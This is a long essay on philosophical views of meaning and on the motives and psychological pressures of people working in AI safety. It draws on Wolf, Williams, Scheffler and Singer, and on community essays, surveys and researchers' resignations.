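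People who accept the sole-source claim might use Wolf's formula to argue that, in an emergency, nothing except preventing catastrophe is worth loving. Wolf's view supports them a little, because she allows that someone can love a thing more than it merits. Perhaps a person who spends 30 hours a week on a garden while humanity is in danger loves it too much. But even if 30 hours is too many, that is no reason to think the garden is worthless or an hour in it is meaningless.

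A different objection is that nobody can say which things are objectively worthy. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, questions whether meaning requires objective value and argues that the usual counterexamples don't show that it does. If Evers is right, and meaning depends only on what a person cares about, then ordinary lives can easily be meaningful. On this view, the sole-source claim could also be true of someone who cared about nothing except preventing extinction, but that would give their colleagues no reason to doubt the meaning they find elsewhere.

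### Why not be a saint?

In *Moral Saints*, her best-known paper, Wolf (1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. She describes two kinds of saint, both of whom devote their lives to the good of others. The Loving Saint finds happiness in other people's happiness and gladly gives up everything else. The Rational Saint wants the same things as most people but sacrifices them out of duty, and feels the loss.

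She complains partly that someone who spends every hour feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Her more serious complaint is that a saint can't encourage such skills for their own sake. They might keep up their golf because a good game will help to secure a large donation, but they can regard the skill only as a happy accident.

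Wolf's example of gourmet cooking is relevant to the idea that time spent on anything but the mission needs an excuse. She thinks no plausible argument could show that making an elaborate duck pâté is a better use of human effort than helping people in need. Anyone who thinks it is all right to make one has therefore decided, as a saint never will, not to justify every activity against a more beneficial alternative.

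All single-minded people miss out on something, and we don't pity Olympic swimmers for it, but Wolf thinks the moral saint is different. A swimmer's passion outweighs her other desires, whereas the desire to be as good as possible seems higher than other desires and so demotes them. The swimmer chooses to skip the party, while the saint believes that going was never a legitimate option. Wolf also finds it odd for anyone to have a passion for morality in general, though she allows that someone could have a passion for a concrete moral goal. By her standard, a researcher so absorbed in the alignment problem that she rarely opens a novel may be like the swimmer, but she is more like the saint if she thinks she needs permission to open one.

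In *Saints*, the philosopher of religion Robert Adams (1984) replied that Wolf had described saints unfairly. He wrote that real saints have rarely been dull, that many people found them immensely attractive, and that "there are joys (and not minor ones) that only saints can know". He has a point, because Wolf derived her saints from a definition and not from biographies. A life devoted to helping others may be richer than she suggests. But if its joys are part of its appeal, then joy matters, and a person who treats every joy as a means to greater output has missed what Adams admires.

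Wolf's argument also relies on common-sense judgements about which lives are admirable. She thinks people ought to like wit, athletic skill and good cooking, and that this gives them a reason not to want to be saints. Someone who doesn't share these judgements will think she has only described what saints give up.

### A reason to go on

Williams thought that some sacrifices are too great for any morality to demand. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he distinguished two sorts of desire. People have some desires only on the assumption that they will go on living, such as the desire for food and a warm place to sleep tomorrow. Other desires, which he called categorical, give a person a reason to go on living at all, such as a father's desire to see his daughter grow up or a novelist's desire to finish her book. Williams used the term "ground projects" for the commitments that give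 people such reasons and help to give their lives meaning.

Bernard Williams argued that it can be unreasonable for a person to give up a ground project for the impartial good, because without it they would have no interest in being part of the world whose good they were promoting. A utilitarian might tell a novelist to abandon her book and take a job in AI policy. If she did, she might find, as Mill did, that she had no real desire for the ends she was working toward.

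A ground project doesn't have to be selfish, and AI safety can be one, so Williams's view doesn't support telling a devoted researcher to care less. But he thinks most people have a network of projects and would have to lose most of them before life lost its meaning. Someone with only one project is very vulnerable if a funder withdraws, a research direction fails or a laboratory rejects their application.

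### If nobody came after us

Some ground projects make sense only if humanity has a future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler used "the afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He asked readers to imagine living a life of normal length, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thought that most people would feel more than grief for their children and friends, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing or stop thinking it worthwhile.

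Scheffler borrowed a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to separate this reaction from fear for loved ones. In it, human beings have become infertile, but everyone now alive can live out their life. He thought a cancer researcher whose results were decades away would have little reason to continue. The same might be true of people who build bridges, reform institutions or add to a scholarly tradition, and he suspected that even art, good food and novels would lose some of their appeal.

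Scheffler drew a surprising conclusion about egoism from the infertility case. Everyone alive today will die, and most people live with that fact without thinking their work is pointless. If they would find it harder to bear that no strangers will be born after them, then in some respects the existence of those strangers matters more to them than their own survival. Mogensen starts from a similar observation in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die even if humanity avoids extinction, many of them horribly and before their time, and the main difference seems to be that others will survive them.

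This gives people a reason to care about extinction that doesn't depend on how many lives the future could hold. Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking, quotes a statement of the same outlook, that what matters is continuing the human story and that "mere survival is not enough" because humanity has injustice to correct and creativity to use.

Work can depend on humanity's survival and still be meaningful for other reasons. A theatre needs electricity to put on an evening performance, but the electrician's work matters because there is a play, and nobody would say that the actors are wasting their time. Similarly, a cancer researcher may need humanity to have a future, but the point of her work is to help patients. Scheffler's thought experiments ask what infertility would take away from cancer research, bridges and novels. They assume that these things have meaning to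 lose, so they would make no sense if reducing existential risk were the only source of meaning.

Scheffler's claims about how people would react are conjectures. Harry Frankfurt, in a reply printed in the same book, thought many things would keep their value, including music, friendship and the relief of pain. Wolf, who also replied, wondered whether people might get over their initial despair and find reason to look after one another. Humanity will also die out eventually, which complicates his view. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy, Alvy, stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Most people laugh at Alvy, but if extinction in a century would make homework pointless, it is hard to explain why extinction in billions of years would not.

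Scheffler's scenarios also assume that humanity's end is certain, whereas people in AI safety deal in probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 20 years. If a medical study will take 20 years to help anybody, there is still a 70% chance that patients will be alive to benefit. The study loses 30% of its expected benefit, which is a good reason to want the risk reduced but not to call the study meaningless. An evening of music with friends loses nothing, unless Scheffler's more speculative suspicion about art and pleasure is correct.

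### How much can morality demand?

Utilitarians reply to Williams and Wolf that the people who die for lack of help had ground projects too. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, gave the best-known argument of this kind in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), written during a famine in East Bengal. He argued that if you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will ruin your clothes. His explanation was that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This principle applies even when the child is far away or millions of other people could also help.

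Singer thought that the principle, taken strictly, requires people to keep giving until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. He also offered a weaker version, under which people need to give up only what has no moral significance, such as fashionable clothes. Even that would change most people's lives considerably. In a later book, *How Are We to Live?* (1993), he presented an ethical life as a fulfilling one. Wolf cites the book as an example of the view that a satisfying life requires involvement in something larger than oneself.

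In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued against the ordinary belief that people may sometimes do less good than they could. The natural defence of this belief is that doing more would demand too great a sacrifice. Kagan replied that the same reasoning would excuse doing harm. For example, if avoiding a £5,000 loss excuses letting a stranger die, it should also excuse killing a stranger, which almost nobody accepts. Defenders of ordinary morality therefore need a separate rule against doing harm, and Kagan argued that nobody had satisfactorily justified that rule either. He thought the stricter standard could be right even though hardly anyone lives up to it, since people may simply be failing to do what they should.

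Philosophers still disagree about whether Singer and Kagan are right, and their conclusions shouldn't be dismissed just because they are unwelcome. But both assume that many things matter. Singer's principle compares the good a person can do with the importance of what they would have to give up, which makes sense only if the things they give up can be important. Kagan counts the interests of the person making the sacrifice equally with everyone else's. If he is right, Wolf might have to leave the butterfly costume unfinished and Mara might have to miss her father's dinner, but each would still lose something of value.

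Peter Railton, another American philosopher, thought people could accept a strict standard of this kind without constantly calculating. His paper "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) separates the standard that makes an act right from the method a person uses to decide what to do. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can easily confuse the two. A "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts that the right act is the one with the best results, but doesn't try to work out the results each time, because people who do that often make things worse.

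Railton's example is Juan, who is devoted to his wife, Linda. When a friend asks how the marriage fits with his principles, given how many needier people he could help, Juan says that close relationships are among the best things people have, and that breaking them up for some higher goal would soon make the world worse. He agrees that he can't always put his family first, but says that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out or lose touch.

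In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live in different cities, and he makes an extra trip to see her because she is feeling low. He could have sent the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may be the wrong act by a consequentialist standard. But a man who could coolly cancel it would have a different character, and might do less good over his lifetime. So the best character for Juan to have may sometimes lead him to do the wrong thing.

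This resembles the argument that rest is worthwhile because it makes people more effective, but Juan is thinking about Linda when he boards the plane, and he isn't going in order to become a more effective donor. Railton also rejected the idea that only pleasure has final value, and he thought people can value things such as relationships, knowledge and beauty for their own sake. Still, if Juan became convinced that his devotion did more harm than good overall, he would try to change it. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years might apply the same test and find time with friends harder to justify than Juan did in 1984. Railton's reply therefore refutes the idea that a consequentialist has to treat friends as tools, but it doesn't guarantee that a consequentialist can justify taking a weekend off.

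### The argument inside the movement

Effective altruists have debated this among themselves, usually drawing more on their own lives than on theory. Julia Wise, who worked on community support at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote "You have more than one goal, and that's fine" (2019) after noticing that newcomers seemed nervous at events, as if someone would judge everything in their lives by its cost-effectiveness. She admits that many young people in the movement do think that way and that she used to. Her own goals include improving the world, enjoying time with her children, being a good wife and keeping up her friendships. She sets aside different times for different goals, such as Sunday morning for making pancakes and Monday morning for work.

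Wise advises being clear about which goal a decision serves. If she gives money to a friend's fundraiser for a sick uncle, she does it to support her friend, and the money comes from the same budget as coffee. She keeps a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and she decides how to spend it by looking hard at the evidence and ignoring her personal attachments. That way, she doesn't have to pretend that the uncle's fundraiser is the best charity in the world. Wise leaves it to each reader to decide how large each budget should be, a question Singer would certainly raise. She therefore shows how to live with several goals but doesn't prove that morality permits it.

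Yudkowsky's *Something to Protect* described strict loyalty to a higher cause, but his later story "Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child" (2021) warns against a similar kind of strictness. It takes place partly in an invented civilisation where teachers present children with a version of Singer's pond. The children agree that they would ruin expensive clothes to save a life, and the teachers then press them on why they don't spend the same sum on saving strangers elsewhere. The lesson is meant to warn them that a clever argument can persuade one part of a person to crush another. The children learn to notice when this is happening and to look for a settlement that both parts can accept, even if it takes time.

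This is an incomplete answer to Singer, because an argument can cause inner conflict and still be right. It works better as advice on what to do with an argument one can't yet refute. Someone who finds the case for total devotion convincing doesn't have to give up music immediately.

In "Effective altruism in the garden of ends" (2022), Tyler Alterman, who helped to start the conference series EA Global, describes reading an essay that put the cost of saving a child's life at about $800. He reckoned that he could raise that much in the time it took to watch a film, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer. He began working 12 to 14 hours a day and gave up art, girlfriends, old friends and phoning his mother. When his energy ran low, he allowed himself some of these things again, but only to restore his energy for work. While he watched films and wrote poems, part of him urged,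 "Refresh me faster!", and when he danced by a lake in Oakland, he wondered how to dance usefully. By his own account, this left him feeling worse than abstinence had, and he eventually lost the will to live.

Alterman's recovery began when he asked where his obligation came from. He didn't think it came from God, physics or society. He then reimagined the pond example so that the universe had declared him permanently good whether or not he helped, and found that he still wanted to save the child. So did 96% of the 697 people who answered a similar question in his Twitter poll. He concluded that he had been using obligation to force himself to do something he already wanted to do. Once he thought of helping as one of his own desires, he could no longer see why it should overrule his desires for love, music and dancing, which he also wanted for their own sake.

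Alterman's argument has a gap. He looked for somebody who would punish him if he stopped helping and found nobody, but people can have obligations that no one will enforce, such as a promise to someone who has since died. A philosopher who thinks moral duties exist independently of what anyone wants, as Kagan's argument seems to assume, will say that Alterman has both a desire and a duty to help. One commenter on the essay asked whether, on Alterman's view, people who don't care about others would have no duties at all. Another thought his earlier view was right, since his own joys are no more important than anybody else's.

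His experience is more useful as a test of treating pleasures purely as fuel. It is only one case, and he explains in the comments that an illness that began some months after his burnout made things worse. But it fits what Setiya and Wolf would predict. He had brought dancing back into his life without letting it matter, and it didn't nourish him. Alterman now thinks people often do a thing better when they do it for its own sake, and he recalls Anna Salamon proposing "rationality for rationality's sake" for the sake of existential risk. A sympathetic commenter said this had "the flavour of a trick" and argued that to value music for itself, a person has to accept that they might really end up doing less good.

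*Instead of Your Life's Purpose*, an essay from outside the philosophical journals, accepts that possibility more readily. It argues that most people need a "portfolio of meaning", with sources such as love, creative work, good deeds and membership of a family or a faith. It warns that people with only one source reshape themselves for efficiency, whether their goal is to distribute bed nets, win souls for Jesus or "stop Skynet", the AI in the *Terminator* films. But it grants that some people have found fulfilment in devoting their lives to a cause. It suggests that people with an overpowering interest in one thing aren't grasping at meaning and would rather be reading about that thing.

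## What do people in AI safety say motivates them?

The claim that everyone in AI safety is motivated only by reducing existential risk is false if even one person has another motive. In her July 2026 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez said that she does. She tells herself that she wants to work harder purely for the sake of impact. On reflection, she also wants people to admire her and her manager to see her as a good student. She still thinks impact is the main reason she finds it so hard to rest, but "it isn't all about impact".

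Greenberg answered that human beings have dozens of drives. People avoid needless effort, which is why they walk in straight lines, and they want their community to accept them, probably because 50,000 years ago an outcast would have died. They also reason about what they ought to do, but he thinks their principles operate alongside these drives and don't override them. He was describing human nature in general, not reporting a finding about AI safety. If he is right, though, nobody does anything for just one reason, so the factual form of the claim is false of everybody.

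That is a rather weak refutation. Someone could grant that Rodriguez works hard partly to impress her manager and still hold that only the danger explains why she chose this career. People may have different reasons for entering the field, staying in it and working late.

### Catastrophe and self-preservation

Rodriguez's account of how she took up the work does begin with existential risk. When she became convinced the risks were real, she felt she had learned something important and true, and that she had a chance to work on a problem few people took seriously. Mrinank Sharma gives a similar reason in *Why I Left Anthropic*, which includes the letter he wrote to his colleagues when he resigned from the AI company in February 2026. He had arrived in San Francisco two years earlier, just after finishing his PhD, wanting to contribute to AI safety. His work included developing defences against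 AI-assisted bioterrorism.

Rob Bensinger's reason, that AI might kill him and everyone he loved, was more personal. Even two people who work only to reduce existential risk may have different motives, if one wants only to protect their family and the other wants to protect humanity's long future. If a catastrophe due in ten years came in two hundred instead, the first would have most of what they wanted, but the second would have gained very little.

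### Interest, craft and company

Rodriguez also found the ideas interesting and enjoyable in themselves, "almost like a good sci-fi novel", and she feels strange and awkward about that. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told her that this kind of early high is common.

Greenberg wasn't surprised, because people find it very attractive to think they have special knowledge about the fate of the world. He saw the same attraction in many other areas of life. He added that this belief can give people something meaningful to work on and connect them to others who share it. A researcher who has spotted a real danger and a member of a doomsday sect can both enjoy feeling that they know something others don't, so the enjoyment isn't evidence of whether the danger is real. It is still a motive, and people could easily mistake it for concern about the world.

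There is less evidence of people taking pleasure in skilled work. Sharma's letter expresses pride in his work, which is close to enjoyment but not quite the same, since people can be proud of projects they hated. He lists what he had finished at Anthropic, including one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He is "especially proud" of setting up ways for the company to be more open internally about whether it was living up to its values.

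In *Making meaning better*, Ajeya Cotra describes something more like professional conscience. She is now occupied more with details than with awe at the mission, and she thinks this is right because "the point is to do my job well". Wanting to do a job well may be enough to keep someone working on days when they feel nothing about the mission.

In his farewell letter, Sharma thanked his colleagues for their "considerable kindness" and recalled reading a Mary Oliver poem to some of them on a team retreat. People usually praise colleagues in such letters, so this is weak evidence that friendship kept him at the company. Cotra now looks for meaning partly outside her job, in writing, in group music and ritual, and in doing beautiful things for her friends. Friendship adds meaning to her life without being a reason to do the job, so a list of people's motives for the work can leave out other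 things that matter to them.

### Admiration and money

Later in the interview, Rodriguez said a lot of her motivation is fear of disappointing people or being judged by them. For example, she might want to learn about a subject because she thinks others will look down on her for not knowing enough about it. Greenberg thought that a community which gives people credit for working hardest or doing the most good can lead its members to compete over who can "grind themselves the hardest", and that some carry on even when nobody admires them for it any more.

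Motives are hard to infer from behaviour. Long hours don't prove that researchers are devoted to the mission, because one may stay until midnight out of fear for the world while another worries about what his colleagues will think if he goes home.

Few people in the field volunteer that they do it for the money. The closest public evidence is about someone who gave money up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he therefore had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His Anthropic shares could have been worth a lot. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to list on the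 stock market at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

Coxon's choice shows that money didn't decide whether he stayed, but it may still have influenced his decision to join. His choice also isn't evidence of what motivated colleagues who faced the same choice and waited. Axios pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Pay may well be a stronger motive than public statements suggest, especially for people whose skills would earn them a high salary anywhere in the AI industry.

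### Harms that are already here

Some safety work deals with problems that people have now. Sharma studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, and his last project was about how AI assistants could "make us less human or distort our humanity". A person can worry about a chatbot that agrees with everything a lonely user tells it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

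Existential risk is seldom the main worry among AI researchers in general. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, an open question about what worried them most, only 3% put existential risk first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts the answers with headlines about researchers fixated on long-term threats. Most of these researchers don't work on AI safety, and the question was about worries, not motives. But newcomers to safety increasingly come from ordinary computer science departments, and at least some of them probably still have other concerns.

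### What surveys have asked

Several surveys come close to asking about motive. The closest was the effective altruism movement's own survey in 2017, which asked 1,837 people whether they saw effective altruism as an opportunity, a moral duty or an obligation. The question came from a debate Peter Singer started about whether doing a great deal of good is an obligation or an opportunity. Katie Gertsch, who wrote up the results, thought the question gave a view of why people were effective altruists.

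The 2017 survey replaced the 2015 option "both" with "moral duty", and about as many people chose "moral duty" in 2017 as had chosen "both" in 2015. The share who saw effective altruism only as an opportunity stayed the same. The share who saw it only as an obligation fell significantly, but the change in options makes that fall hard to interpret. Several commenters couldn't tell a moral duty from an obligation, and one wanted the survey to ask how people felt about effective altruism as well as what they thought of it.

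Asking people whether they see preventing extinction as a duty or an opportunity can't show whether it is their only source of meaning and motivation, however well the question is worded. People who care only about extinction could give either answer, and so could people who care equally about extinction, malaria and chicken welfare.

In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other effective altruists, recruited through advertisements on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes questionnaires on personality, moral values and opinions about the field. AE Studio reported no question about why people did the work.

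AE Studio's survey asked alignment researchers to describe a typical member of their profession. A language model's summary of the answers included "pragmatic altruism" and a combination of ambition with intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake. Researchers may be franker about their colleagues' ambition than about their own. But they were still describing a group they belong to, perhaps flatteringly, since they also credited it with high intelligence and excellent reasoning.

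Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion. AE Studio suggested that this sensitivity might partly explain why people become interested in these causes, but the survey can't rule out the reverse, that years of thinking about catastrophe make people more anxious.

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of some 1,850 effective altruists rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* When asked how the movement should divide its resources, the most engaged respondents said 38.9% should go to causes aimed at the long-term future, 29.6% to helping people in the near term and 26.1% to helping animals.

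Someone who thought only existential risk mattered would presumably not give more than half of the movement's money to other causes. But the respondents were dividing the movement's budget, not explaining their own careers, and many of them don't work on AI.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a survey in which 61 people said what they planned to do after an introductory AI safety course. Most wanted a job, an internship or a fellowship, and only two meant to apply for funding. These answers don't explain what motivated their plans. Greenberg's survey for the podcast, which had between 60 and 110 respondents depending on the question, covered the psychological strains of the work, including burnout.

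None of these surveys included a direct question about why people work in AI safety. A useful survey would let respondents say how much of their motivation comes from each of several reasons, with separate questions about why they entered the field and why they stay.

### How much do safety researchers disagree about extinction?

People in AI safety give very different public estimates of the risk of extinction, which makes it harder to believe that fear of it is their only motive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon's resignation that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10%, as Nolan reported. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Hubinger's is a minimum and covers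 only the next decade.

Surveys provide more evidence of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else than of differences among safety researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

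Safety researchers made up only about 9% of that sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Each of their nine average ratings is a multiple of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people with a similar background can't show how opinion varies across a field of more than a thousand.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covered a wider range of opinions and backgrounds, because the interviewer chose experts partly for those differences. Even so, nobody from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, was available to take part, although many participants criticised it. AE Studio also found disagreement about what to do. More than 60% of the alignment researchers it surveyed supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

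Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could still devote a career to reducing it and have no other motive, so wide disagreement about the risk isn't by itself evidence of other motives. Researchers' estimates would be better evidence of what motivates them if they also said what they would do if those estimates fell. Someone who lowered their estimate from 30% to one in a million and carried on with the same research would have some other reason for doing it.

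### Two resignations

People rarely explain in public why they do their jobs, but some explain why they leave. Sharma wrote that he wanted to contribute in a way that felt "fully in my integrity" and made more use of what was particular to him. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, both in himself and at Anthropic, where staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He hoped to explore a poetry degree, practise "courageous speech" and do more coaching and community building.

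The simplest reading of his letter is that he cared about the danger and about several other things, and that by February 2026 the job no longer left enough room for the others. He says he wants to explore the questions that feel essential to him, and he doesn't justify that wish by its effect on the world. If reducing existential risk had been his only motive, one would expect him to argue that poetry reduces it more than defences against bioterrorism do. He goes some way towards this, writing that the world is in peril from a series of connected crises, that human wisdom must grow as fast as human power, and that poetic truth has something essential to contribute to how people develop technology. With some effort, one could therefore read the whole letter as a change of strategy.

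SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) that Coxon resigned over concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve their own capabilities. In his statement, he wrote that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

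Fear of catastrophe seems to have been enough to make Coxon give up his job and his unvested shares. That sacrifice makes his resignation better evidence of his motive than a statement alone would be. But he is a borderline example of an AI safety worker, because he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, most recently on the team responsible for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. His fear doesn't explain what had attracted him to that work, and it leaves open whether he once accepted the argument he attributes to Anthropic's staff, that no rival would be as responsible.

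Coxon was also writing to persuade. In his post, which drew more than 115 million views, he urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. Someone trying to persuade colleagues will naturally stress the reason that applies to all of them and leave out private ones, such as boredom or a difficult manager. There is no sign that Coxon had such private reasons, but he would be unlikely to mention them in a public appeal.

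### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

If a questionnaire had asked Rodriguez for her main reason for working hard, she would probably have ticked "impact". That answer would have been true as far as she could tell, but it would have left out the part of her motivation that she discovered only by reflecting. She already explained her hard work entirely by impact, the motive her community respects most.

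Other people in the movement feel that pressure too. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 436 people, or 37% of those who answered the question, said that insecurity about not being "EA enough" sometimes kept them from acting or taking part more. People who worry about falling short of a standard have a reason to describe themselves as meeting it. Professional incentives encourage this too, since an applicant who has heard that employers look for sincere dedication to AI safety is unlikely to start a job interview by talking about salary.

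People may also overestimate how strongly their peers feel about AI risk. AE Studio surveyed effective altruists, asking them to rate causes and predict how the rest of the community would rate them. Most respondents thought AI risk was a somewhat promising cause, but they overwhelmingly predicted that others would call it very promising. A commenter on the EA Forum version of the results objected that larger surveys found much stronger support for work on AI risk, particularly among highly engaged members. If so, a newcomer who spends time with the most committed people may judge their views correctly but wrongly assume that everyone else shares them. Either way, someone who thinks that all their colleagues are there to prevent extinction will hesitate to say that they are drawn to the work by interesting puzzles.

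Bias can also lead people to overstate unflattering motives. Rationalists and effective altruists admire people who examine themselves honestly, and Rodriguez was speaking on a programme about the psychological costs of the work, where admitting that she wanted admiration was likely to earn sympathy. Her admission is still more informative than a claim to pure altruism, because it is less flattering. But we can't tell from it how large a part admiration plays, and she may not know either.

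Surveys also miss most people who have left the field. AE Studio accepted alignment researchers only if they had grant funding at the time, and it recruited them through forums that people who have quit may no longer read. Without data on people who left, the surveys can't show which motives last. They would miss both a researcher who was driven by the mission and burned out, and one who came for the puzzles and left for a better-paid job.

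## How does a save-the-world framing put pressure on people?

Plenty of people believe their job may help prevent a catastrophe and still sleep well. Others have described several kinds of pressure that the belief put on them or on people they know. Nearly all of this evidence comes from personal essays and the comments beneath them. It can show how a pressure works but not how many people feel it, since people who are coping well have little reason to write about it.

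### Work that is never finished

A person trying to prevent human extinction can't finish the job and go home, as a plumber can after mending a leak, because the risk is still there in the evening and another hour of work might reduce it. Once someone accepts, as Daniel did with the seabirds, that the need is greater than anything they could give, they may feel they have to justify stopping each time.

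Over 12 years, Anna Salamon talked to a few hundred people who were starting to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, and she came to think that the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. In one of her examples, a person used to feel fine about buying a hot cocoa because there was nothing important to do with the money. Now they wonder whether to give it up for good, whether to agonise over each cup, and whether buying one shows that they don't care. In another, someone goes to the beach because it is on their to-do list, as part of a plan to avoid burning out.

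A save-the-world framing can make people ask whether even a cocoa is worth buying. The price hardly matters to AI safety, but having to settle the same question every day is a strain. A trip to the beach may also not be very restful if someone goes because they were told to.

Ben Pace apparently doesn't feel this strain, which suggests that believing in an endless need isn't enough to cause it. In a comment on Valentine's LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Pace wrote that he works 50 hours in some weeks and 70 in others, and takes as little holiday as he can. He thought he would work about as hard if his timelines were five years shorter or fifteen years longer, because he has an endless list of things he wants to build. Another commenter worried about him, saying that bankers and consultants talk the same way on their path to burnout.

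In Spencer Greenberg's survey, more respondents reported difficulty switching off than burnout, which fits the idea of a need without limit. But doctors and company founders also have trouble switching off. The idea would look weaker if people who work equally long hours for much smaller stakes found it just as hard to rest.

### Being good enough to save the world

Someone can believe that AI safety matters enormously and be content to leave it to others, but this is much harder if their self-respect depends on contributing. A LessWrong commenter described such people as trapped between the thought that the world will burn unless they throw their whole life into the problem and the thought that they aren't good enough to make a difference even if they do. Each rejection strengthens the second thought without weakening the first.

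In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the rationalist Ozy Brennan writes that many people who expect AI to threaten humanity soon don't have the skills for policy work or technical research. The luckier ones pile up rejections or drift between small grants and badly run non-profits. Others conclude that their depression, trauma or procrastination is keeping them from preventing human extinction, and will do anything to fix it.

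Getting a job in AI safety doesn't necessarily relieve the pressure. Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that teaches workshops on reasoning.) As she noticed more ways in which other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem, she took on more responsibility, until she felt that solving it was uniquely her job. Several people around her said that humanity would have had no real chance without Eliezer Yudkowsky.

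Taylor thinks the talk of specialness pushed people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities, and made the group more inward-looking. She doesn't think such beliefs are always wrong, because some achievements do depend on a few unusual people. She still considers her own work rare and important.

Musicians and academics also tie their self-worth to success and rank one another, without any thought of extinction. The save-the-world framing may add to this pressure, but none of these writers checked whether a rejection from an AI safety fellowship hurts more than one from an equally selective programme in another field.

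### Living in a state of alarm

Valentine, who took part in CFAR's early years, thinks the people worried about AI have relied for about two decades on frightening others into donating, joining the research or frightening still more people. He says this makes sense in a burning house, where everyone needs to get out at once. But in a house that is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightening the occupants would leave them exhausted and in just as much danger.

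In an earlier essay, from 2022, he made the stronger claim that if a person's body is in emergency mode, and their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they aren't seeing reality accurately. One reader replied with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he opens a lock with a five-digit code. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second would take him almost 28 hours. No single minute is decisive, but he has every reason to start immediately. Another reader answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help the prisoner enter the numbers. Both readers seem to be right, because a person can treat a problem as urgent without panicking.

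Some people can't stay alarmed even when they think they should. *a defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes living in two worlds. In the slow world, an idle day does no harm because there will always be more days, while in the fast world only a single-digit number of years is left. The author can bear the fast world for minutes or hours before snapping back, like someone pulling a hand out of ice water, and regards life in the slow world as a form of denial, though one that allows ordinary life to continue.

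News about AI can make people anxious again. A commenter on Valentine's 2025 post thought a catastrophe before 2030 was plausible but was calm by default. They felt stressed when OpenAI did something attention-grabbing, or when a new paper made them check whether their optimism had been a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, said in the same thread that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen again, after years in which they hadn't.

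These reports suggest that stress follows forecasts for at least some people. Two commenters on the 2022 essay are evidence against a general rule. They said Valentine's description didn't match their inner experience at all, and one added that AI was still likely to wipe out humanity.

### The values people think they should have

The most detailed explanation is in Logan Strohl's *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023). Strohl thinks effective altruists usually burn out because they spend a long time serving the values they think they should have and neglecting the values they do have. Strohl defines a value as a drive that moves a person to choose one action over another. For example, a hike with a set of watercolours feels good to Strohl before, during and after, because it satisfies drives towards novelty, growth and beauty.

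The essay describes an imagined version of its author whose real values include comfort, excitement, beauty, power, social harmony, accuracy, a long life and the wellbeing of others. This person learns that nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everyone, and is more frightened than ever. The danger directly threatens only two of the values, a long life and other people's wellbeing. But none of the others can be satisfied if humanity is destroyed, so the person concludes that they need a new strategy.

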